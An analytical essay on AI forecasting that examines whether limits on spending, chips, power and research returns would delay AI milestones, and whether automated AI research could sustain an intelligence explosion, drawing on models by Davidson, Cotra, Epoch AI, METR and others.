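The power supply for AI is limited more by construction time than by money. Berg and Ho calculate that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of national output as the Apollo program. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The generating plant would cost only about $8 billion, but power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a government could avoid this delay by claiming gas plants that companies already plan to open in 2027 and using its legal powers to put the project's orders first. Private developers have no such powers. They also compete for the same chips, whereas pooling them would by itself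 give the largest project four to five times as much computation.

Chip factories are a tighter limit. Davidson looked for evidence of how fast chip production could grow if the whole world were trying to expand it:

- TSMC's revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021.
- Most countries in the Second World War raised munitions output by 20% to 45% a year. They often did it by refitting existing factories, which won't work for advanced chips.
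- A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, growth would be 14% to 35% a year.

He settled on 22%, continuously compounded, and said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. None of the three comparisons is a close match, and he called his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

AI spending has grown much faster than 22% a year because AI started out using a small share of the world's chips. In 2022, AI chips brought in perhaps $20 billion of the chip industry's $550 billion in revenue, so manufacturers could make more of them by making fewer other chips. The $800 billion going into AI and data centres in 2026 is more than the whole chip industry's revenue in 2022, though it also pays for buildings, power and Nvidia's large profit margin. As AI takes up more of the industry's capacity,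 its growth must slow toward the rate at which manufacturers add factories.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is already scarce, and Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve describe it as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. When supply can't keep up, extra spending pushes up prices, so computation grows less than spending does. Davidson left this effect out of his estimates.

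Research budgets can also grow faster than the supply of researchers. TSMC's workforce grew by only 8% a year between 2009 and 2020, and Davidson doubted that output could grow by 30% a year for long without faster hiring. His figure of 17% annual growth for hardware research would double the field about every four years, largely with recruits from finance, physics and materials science. Scientists can change fields quickly when they have a reason to. The number of papers on covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, although Davidson doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the established experts. If hiring lags behind spending, employers will bid up the pay of existing engineers, and less research will have been done by the time spending nears its ceiling.

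## How long a delay the forecasting models predict

A spending ceiling delays a milestone only if AI is still some way from the milestone when spending levels off. The length of the delay depends on how far there is left to go and on how much growth falls:

delay = D × (1/growth after − 1/growth before)

D is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute still has to grow, and both growth rates are continuously compounded. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that D is large when the ceiling is reached.

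### A calculation by hand

In Cotra's forecast, spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 28% a year, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. A spending ceiling cuts their combined growth from 84% to 59% a year, so Davidson's ten-thousandfold gap between 20% and 100% automation (D = 9.21) takes 15 to 16 years to close instead of 11.

The calculation so far assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before. If growth in research input also slows to 3% a year, the wait is about 41 years. With an r of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, growth in effective compute eventually falls to 3% + 5.2 × 3% + 1.25 × 3%, or about 22% a year.

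The 41-year figure is an illustration and a poor forecast. It leaves out research done by AI and assumes the slowdown happened long ago. Past research still counts when budgets level off, so progress slows gradually. If growth in research input falls from a rate g to a lower rate n, cumulative research after t years is 1 + g(e^(nt) − 1)/n times its starting level. After 25 years, cumulative research has risen threefold in hardware and ninefold in software. Price-performance is then about 300 times higher, algorithmic efficiency is 16 times higher and spending has doubled, which together close the ten-thousandfold gap. The gradual slowdown cuts the wait from 41 years to 25. For a given r, a parallelisation penalty would make the slowdown even more gradual.

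### The same calculation with 2026 figures

Progress is now much faster than Cotra forecast. Banks expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to grow by about 37% in 2027, and price-performance has been rising by 49% a year. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency include threefold and sixfold. These imply an r of about 1.3 and 2.1, respectively, when research input is measured by the staff of leading AI companies. The table shows how many years effective compute would take to grow ten-thousandfold at each set of rates.

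| What slows to 3% a year | Cotra's rates | 2026, algorithms 3× a year | 2026, algorithms 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Spending on training | 15.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Spending on training and software research | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| Spending on training and all research | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| The same, long after the slowdown | 41 | 41 | 37 |

With 2026 figures, a ceiling on training costs alone delays AI milestones by less than a year. Better algorithms now account for more than half of the growth in effective compute, so most of the delay comes from slower software research. Chip research contributes less to the delay, and its budget could keep growing faster than the economy for years after spending on AI computation levels off.

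The software rows are pessimistic in one respect, because they count only staff and not the growing amount of computation that the same research budget would buy.

### Davidson's simulation

In Davidson's model, these growth rates depend on investment and on AI. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to work out the share of tasks that AI can automate. It then updates its values for chips, algorithms and spending. AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. It also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. Returns to research worsen as chips and algorithms approach fixed limits.

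Investment jumps at "wake up", Davidson's term for the point when companies and governments grasp what AI could be worth. In the main text of Open Philanthropy's published summary, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, though a footnote gives 3%. Growth in the labour and equipment used for hardware research then rises from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in software research labour rises from 20% to 25%. Developers also quickly devote a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run.

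Davidson built up his estimate in stages, each for the time between 20% and 100% automation:

- With rising investment but no help from AI, a rough calculation gives 8 years.
- A simulation of the same case gives 12 years, because it includes more of the things that slow progress.
- Adding AI's contribution to research and output cuts this to 5 years.
- Across 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

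The drop from 12 years to 5 is close to what a simple model predicts. The model assumes that the automated share of research tasks, x, would rise steadily without AI's help, and that automation speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Going from 20% to 100% then takes 0.8 units of time without the speed-up and 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units with it, which is 2.5 times as fast. The simple model leaves out diminishing returns, which the full simulation includes, so the results are similar partly because of other effects in the simulation, such as faster economic growth.

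In the simulation, algorithmic progress speeds up most just before full automation. In the median run, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and every 0.2 years one year before. Algorithmic efficiency in 2026 is already improving faster than in the median run two years before full automation, since even a threefold yearly gain means a doubling every seven or eight months.

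Davidson calculated the median of 2.9 years only from runs that reach full automation by 2100, so it leaves out at least a tenth of the runs, the ones that matter most for delay. Across all runs, the median date is 2043, but the 80th percentile is 2070. His model typically predicts a fast transition, but a long delay is well within its range.

### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson varied one input at a time to see which most affected the speed of the transition. The computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation, the parallelisation penalty and the returns to software research. Neither the returns to hardware research nor the spending ceilings were among the seven inputs he listed. In most runs, AI reaches full automation before spending on training runs reaches its ceiling of about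 1% of world output, so premise 4 is usually false in his model.

Doubling r for software from 1.25 to 2.5 makes full automation arrive only about three years earlier. The effect is small because research is growing quickly by then and AI is doing more of it. In the hand calculation, where research grows by 3% a year, the same change would eventually double the rate of software progress.

His results also depend on inputs that nobody can measure well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, criticises the model because its output depends mostly on highly uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate. The fall from 12 years to 5 supports this criticism. The model predicts a short transition mostly because of its assumption about premise 5, and without that assumption even a large rise in human investment leaves a wait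 of more than a decade.

### How much distance is left

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, automating 20% of cognitive tasks would take a training run of 10³² FLOP and automating all of them would take 10³⁶. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, or about 5 × 10³⁰ if they have improved sixfold a year. On Davidson's best guess, full automation would therefore take between 200,000 and 14 million times as much effective compute as that run.

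At the 2026 rates, that would take about five years if algorithms improve sixfold a year and nine years if they improve threefold. Spending would level off sooner, between about 2028 and 2031, if investors treat AI like earlier technologies. Premise 4 is therefore plausible on Davidson's own numbers. It fails in most of his simulations because he assumed a much higher ceiling and more help from AI.

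If growth in the cost of training runs slows to 3% a year at the end of 2029, full automation is delayed by between three months and just over a year. If growth in the number of staff doing software research also slows to 3% a year, the delay is between two and eleven years. Both ranges leave out research done by AI.

The starting guess of 10³⁶ FLOP could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. When Davidson repeated the simulation with a median of about 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033. If 10³¹ is right, the models of 2026 are within a factor of about 2 to 140 of the requirement, and spending could level off without causing much delay. Raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays full automation by six years in Davidson's best-guess runs, from 2044 to 2050, and by 12 years with Cotra's fixed trends. The delay is shorter in Davidson's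 runs because AI speeds up later progress.

AI can also reach a given level of performance with a smaller training run if it uses more computation on each problem. Davidson estimated that this could cut the required training run by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and bring full automation about five years sooner. Developers have since adopted the method widely. It shifts some of the computation from training to running the models, which still requires chips.

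### GATE and the problem of predicting investment

Davidson chose the growth rates that follow "wake up" by hand. *GATE* instead calculates investment from the returns it would earn. Spending on chips, factories and research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. The model adds a cost for rapid expansion to represent the difficulty of building factories and data centres quickly.

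Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought it modelled the reinvestment of AI's earnings in chip factories better than Davidson's work had. This matters for premise 3 because a cap at a fixed percentage of output doesn't depend on how profitable AI becomes, whereas in GATE higher returns justify higher spending.

But the $25 trillion of immediate investment recommended in GATE's baseline is about a fifth of world output and roughly 30 times expected world spending on AI and data centres in 2026. The model's planner has perfect foresight, counts every benefit to society and doesn't need to persuade lenders, whereas an actual company keeps only part of the benefit. An optional setting accounts for benefits that investors can't capture, which should reduce investment.

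GATE is therefore a poor guide to when spending will level off. Its results do suggest that a ceiling of 2% to 5% of American output would come from investors' caution, since the potential gains could justify spending far more. Investors might quickly raise that ceiling after a convincing demonstration of what AI can do. This inference depends on GATE's assumption that enough effective compute will automate the economy's tasks. Epoch AI also left out training data and treated the set of tasks as fixed, although new kinds of work could appear as AI takes over existing ones.

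### A slowdown in computation

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts delay directly by estimating how slower growth in computation would affect the trend in AI time horizons. A model's time horizon, as measured by the AI testing organisation METR, is the time humans need to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

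Their argument has three steps. A longer time horizon comes from more effective compute, so its growth rate is a constant γ times the combined growth of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments each use a steady share of a company's research computation, then

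growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of computation

With an estimated γ of 0.454 and an r of 0.95, the time horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of computation, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's computation grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 1.3 a year between 2022 and 2025, which implies that the time horizon doubles every seven months, in line with METR's trend.

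The computation forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending will keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that price-performance will keep improving as it has since 2018. Computation is projected to follow its old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. The table shows the resulting delays compared with a simple extension of the old trend.

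| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

The predicted delay is longer for longer tasks because models reach those time horizons later, so more of the progress happens after growth in computation has slowed. A one-month task is about four times as long as a one-week task, so reaching it takes two more doublings of the time horizon. Those two doublings add about two years to the delay, so each takes roughly 19 months instead of the previous 7. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because models can complete one-month tasks half the time well before they can complete them 80% of the time.

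A ceiling on spending as a share of output would have a similar effect. Computation would still grow at about 0.43 a year, 0.03 from economic growth and 0.40 from better chips. That is a third as fast as OpenAI's computation grew, so the time horizon would double about every 21 months.

The forecast relies on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which developers had trained models of different sizes with nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line as training computation increased by about four orders of magnitude, but there were signs of levelling off among the largest models. When the researchers let γ decline to match, the predicted delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Two model families are weak evidence for so large a change, but the result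 shows how sensitive the forecast is to the curve's shape.

### Whether algorithms slow when computation does

The weakest assumption in this forecast is that experiment compute is the only input to software research. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly for simplicity. They acknowledge that it means AI research labour cannot speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, which in effect assumes premise 5.

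The data from 2018 to 2025 can't show whether the assumption is right, because computation, staff, spending and the time horizon all grew quickly in those years. A model in which algorithms improve because of researchers would fit the data just as well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a period in which growth in computation slowed while the number of researchers kept rising.

The predicted slowdown is moderately smaller if human researchers are counted as an input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that, if staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computation would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, rather than the 50% predicted without labour. If staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill measured at OpenAI, the slowdown would be about 38%. If algorithms did not depend on computation and kept improving at their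 old rate, it would be 26%.

Even this last case implies a delay, since training runs would grow more slowly. The case is also unrealistic, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Companies can reduce the slowdown in training runs by moving computation from experiments to training. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses about a tenth of a company's computation. Raising that share to three-tenths would triple the size of training runs while cutting experiments by less than a quarter. But a company can make that switch only once, and it would increase training runs by less than a year of growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

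OpenAI's projections are also more than a year old, and forecasts of AI spending have tended to be too low. If growth slows in 2030 instead of 2028, AI will be closer to each remaining milestone when the slowdown begins, so the delay will be shorter.

### How the forecasts have done

The models' inputs have mostly been too pessimistic. John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI in 2025, in work summarised by Astral Codex Ten. Training compute was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Cotra's three rates of 28% amount to about 2.3-fold. When Crox put the newer data into Davidson's model, the date for full automation moved to 2030.

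Forecasts of AI's abilities had the same bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

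Short-range forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points, but most of their other predictions were fairly close. Todd expected leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but he now thinks that may be too high.

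Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate how quickly AI capabilities will advance and still predict economic milestones accurately.

This record is good evidence against assuming that past growth rates were already too fast to last. It is weaker evidence against a future delay, because rapid growth in spending also brings the ceiling closer. Its implications for the returns to research depend on why Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.86 a year, far above the 25% he expected after "wake up". With his r of 1.25, that growth implies a 2.9-fold yearly gain, close to the threefold gain in Crox's comparison. On this account, his estimate of r was about right, but he underestimated how fast companies would expand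 research.

But research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year, close to what he expected. If that is the relevant count, r must have been about 5. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but they imply very different slowdowns. Once research input grows by only 3% a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow by about 4% a year with an r of 1.25 and by 16% with an r of 5.3. The count for leading companies is probably the better guide, since much of the wider sector's work never improves the best models. If so, the progress that outpaced earlier forecasts came largely from expanding research rapidly, which human hiring alone can't sustain for long.

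## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

The main reply to premise 5 is that AI can do the extra research. Better algorithms would then also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research input would grow without more spending.

The AI workforce could start out very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a person's working day of research. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI with an expert's ability would cost no more to run than the AI of 2026. At the current pace of efficiency gains, such a workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

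### Why progress speeds up or fades

Davidson gives the example of 1,000 AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips. By the time they have doubled cumulative research input, algorithmic efficiency has doubled r times. If r is above 1, the same chips can then run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of cumulative input takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers do it, so it takes less time.

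The table illustrates this, assuming that the first doubling of cumulative input takes 12 months and that new AI researchers start work only at the end of each doubling. It leaves out the parallelisation penalty.

| r | AI researchers after the first doubling | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,740 | 14 months |
| 1 | 2,000 | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 2,380 | 10 months |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6 months |

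The idea production function gives the same threshold. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is E^λ / A^β. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, research input E is proportional to A, so

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and this acceleration sustains itself without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. When λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls.

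Automating all AI research is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

Even if r is below 1, automating research would speed up progress at first, because the workforce would become much larger, and the boost would fade only later. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, that automation immediately makes research ten times faster, and that r is 0.8 with no parallelisation penalty. After a year, algorithmic efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold, compared with about sixfold at the old pace. By then progress is less than twice as fast as before automation. It falls back to the old pace after nearly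 two years, when algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient as at the start.

That gain would close Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% automation, which would take 11 to 16 years to close under a spending ceiling with no help from AI. The tenfold jump is only an assumption, but it shows that premise 5 can fail even when r is below 1.

### The calculation by Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed above 1. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

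Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Chan and colleagues round up to nine doublings to be safe and get a total of 17 months.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all AI research from the start.
- The number of effective researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. This is clearly right if efficiency means that each AI researcher needs less computation to run. If it means that better models can be trained on the same chips, Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable".
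- Neither data nor computation for experiments holds the research back.
- λ and β keep their historical values while efficiency rises several hundredfold.
- The first doubling takes as long as a doubling does now, so automation brings no immediate jump.

Only the last assumption is cautious. The calculation is also sensitive to λ, whose value of 1.40 is unusually high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas with a parallelisation penalty progress would less than double.

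The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The second row halves both parameters, which leaves r unchanged and fits steady historical growth equally well. The last row uses Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r and sets λ to 1.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.4 | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
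| 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 7.6 years | 2 × 10¹⁵-fold |

The gain required in the first row is smaller than the 700-fold reduction since 2019 in the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. The gain required in the last row is so large that algorithms would almost certainly reach some limit first. In practice, an r just above 1 is therefore much more like an r just below 1 than an r of 1.4.

### Adding up the feedback loops

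AI can help with research long before it can do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to measure the feedback at any stage of automation. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%.

Their basic model has two loops. In one, past discoveries affect how easy the next ones are to make. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to improve algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. The sum of the two strengths is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If that sum is above 1%, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

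Chan and colleagues calculate a strength of 1 − β, or −0.01, for the loop through past discoveries and λ, or 1.40, for the loop through AI researchers. The total is 1.39, well above the threshold. With only partial automation, a 1% improvement in AI raises research input by less than 1%, so the loop through AI researchers is weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI must help research to reach the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. A 2.7-fold gain in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to the index. Because r is 1, maintaining the pace of progress after that gain takes 2.7 times as much research input. Those 6.5 points must therefore raise research productivity at least 2.7-fold,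 or by about 15% per point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain over the same period.

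Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, and a fourfold gain on engineering tasks raises total research output less than fourfold. But 9% is an average, and AI's usefulness has been increasing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency were rising sixfold a year while research input still tripled, r would be 1.6 and the threshold would fall to about 9%. But research input may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

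In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the feedback was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the next generation of models. Chan and colleagues also think that AI had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably close to it.

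An acceleration could also be limited to a few abilities. AI can easily learn to improve algorithms because software can quickly check whether a new one runs faster. It is harder to check whether a business plan or a medical treatment is good. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The research-acceleration milestones would then arrive early, while the economic ones could still be late.

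### Cheaper AI and more able AI

The calculations so far assume that many weak AI researchers can substitute for a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress. AI can become more able, meaning it can do a larger share of research tasks, or cheaper, meaning each chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do. He also counts AI as cheaper if it does the same task better at the same cost.

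Self-sustaining acceleration needs AI to become both cheaper and more capable. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only gets more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so there is less AI labour for each one. The number of AI researchers then stays fixed, and their progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for making AI cheaper and making it more capable, and both must be above 1. The return for cheaper AI is 1.07, as in the table above. For more capable AI, he starts from METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45.

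The 60% figure is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from 96 tasks, and METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most. Research projects can last for months, so Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern in short tasks holds for longer ones. His 95% interval for the return runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

He then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research:

| Result | Share of runs |
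|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the return for more able AI above 1 | 37% |
| Only the return for cheaper AI above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that the return for cheaper AI was the lower of the two in 80% of runs, so the limit is more likely to be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run than how quickly it can do a wider range of tasks.

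Acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

His baseline gain of 2.5-fold a year is low compared with recent estimates, but most of those estimates are for training, whereas his model uses the cost of running AI. His model also leaves out the computation that experiments use, so research could stall for lack of chips even if both returns were above 1.

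### The time between generations

Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' equation implies infinite progress after about 19 months, because infinitely many doublings, each faster than the last, fit into a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines when this could happen. He calls the time each pass around the feedback loop takes the "generation time". For large language models, this could be the time AI needs to develop and train its successor.

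If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each brings a finite improvement, so progress over that period can be extremely fast but not infinite. Ord shows that infinite progress requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI runs on chips that double in speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

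Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping unless the model itself changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's lithography machines could take decades. He expects progress to speed up while automation shortens generation times, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once generation times can't fall further. Eventually it would level off as AI approaches some limit.

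A minimum generation time delays the milestones surprisingly little. With Chan and colleagues' figures, algorithmic efficiency rises ten-thousandfold in about 18 months if research speeds up after every doubling. If research speeds up only with each new model, the same gain takes 21 months when models arrive every three months and 24 when they arrive every six. The three-month case implausibly requires the last model to be more than 100 times as efficient as the one before, but limiting every model to a tenfold gain adds only another three months. Ord's argument rules out the vertical line on the graph, which few researchers expected anyway, but does little to support premise 5.

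Ord notes that many models of an intelligence explosion describe growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. But even unlimited computation might not make AI good at tasks where it can't get clear feedback.

### Loops through chips and the economy

AI can also speed up its own development by improving chips and by making the economy richer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. In the model, AI does part of the research on software, chips and technology in general, so progress in one field raises research input in the others. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research.

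A simplified version of the model shows how the loops add up. The number of AI workers depends on spending on chips, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that AI does a share x of the tasks in every kind of work, and that the number of AI workers rises by 1%. Research input in each field then rises by x%, which has three effects:

- Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by x%, if r for software is 1.
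- Price-performance rises by 5.2x%, if r for hardware is 5.2.
- Economic output rises by about 1.5x%, if labour's share of output is 60% and the economy-wide r is 0.3. Spending on chips rises with it.

Together, these raise the number of AI workers by 7.7x%. Growth feeds on itself if that is more than the original 1%, which happens when x is above 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also gives 13% in its summary as the share of tasks AI would have to automate across the economy.

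This calculation assumes that spending on chips stays a constant share of output. The loops can therefore work even after AI spending reaches its ceiling, because that ceiling rises in dollars as output grows. So Premise 3 can be true without causing a lasting slowdown.

The wider loops can also keep progress from fading when the software loop alone can't. If AI does all software research but r for software is only 0.8, the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and progress fades. Automating 3% of hardware research and of all other work adds another 0.2, which brings the total to the threshold of 1. If r for software were 0.6, 6% would have to be automated. Hardware contributes most because its returns are so high. In this simplified version, automating a task in hardware research strengthens the loops about five times as much as automating one in ordinary production. Davidson and colleagues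 put the ratio at about ten.

AI could shorten a delay even without reaching the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run economic growth. If output grew by 6% a year instead of 3%, research budgets at a fixed share of output would also grow by 6% a year. Long after a spending ceiling had taken effect, effective compute would then grow ten-thousandfold in about 21 years instead of 41.

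The threshold does not show how fast growth would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues note that if the loops are only just strong enough, growth might take many decades to become explosive. Software loops can be quick, but chip loops are slower because they require new designs and factories, and economic loops are slower because firms have to adopt AI. In one of their simulations, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. This result is mainly useful as a sign that the acceleration could take years rather than decades.

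The 13% figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. If r for hardware is 2, the value for Nvidia's own research budget, the required share rises to 22%. More importantly, the figure assumes that firms can always make up for slow human work by using more AI on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues expect bottlenecks in practice and think AI could overcome them only by taking over new tasks fast enough. The required share must be reached in every sector at once, including manufacturing and construction, so the estimate is not contradicted by occupations where AI already does more than 13% of the work without causing explosive growth.

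In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group where Davidson works, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. The chance is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgements rather than estimates from a model. They suggest that the slower loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration, so AI could eventually make up for a spending ceiling, but too late to prevent a delay of several years.

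### Whether r is really above 1

Sceptics can point to the estimates of r that are below 1, such as 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish and 0.96 for OpenAI's staff and computation combined. Eth and Davidson, however, conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

But most estimates of r are probably too high for a loop that relies on software alone, because some algorithms help only when training runs keep growing. In an extreme example by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise capability only until the training run is too small to use them, after which no amount of research by AI raises it further. They also suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might have found different ones if computation had been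 fixed.

A sudden increase in the number of researchers could also lower r. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the objection that research can't always be split among more workers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year. If λ fell from 1.40 to 0.9 as the workforce multiplied, and β stayed at 1.01, r would drop from about 1.4 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

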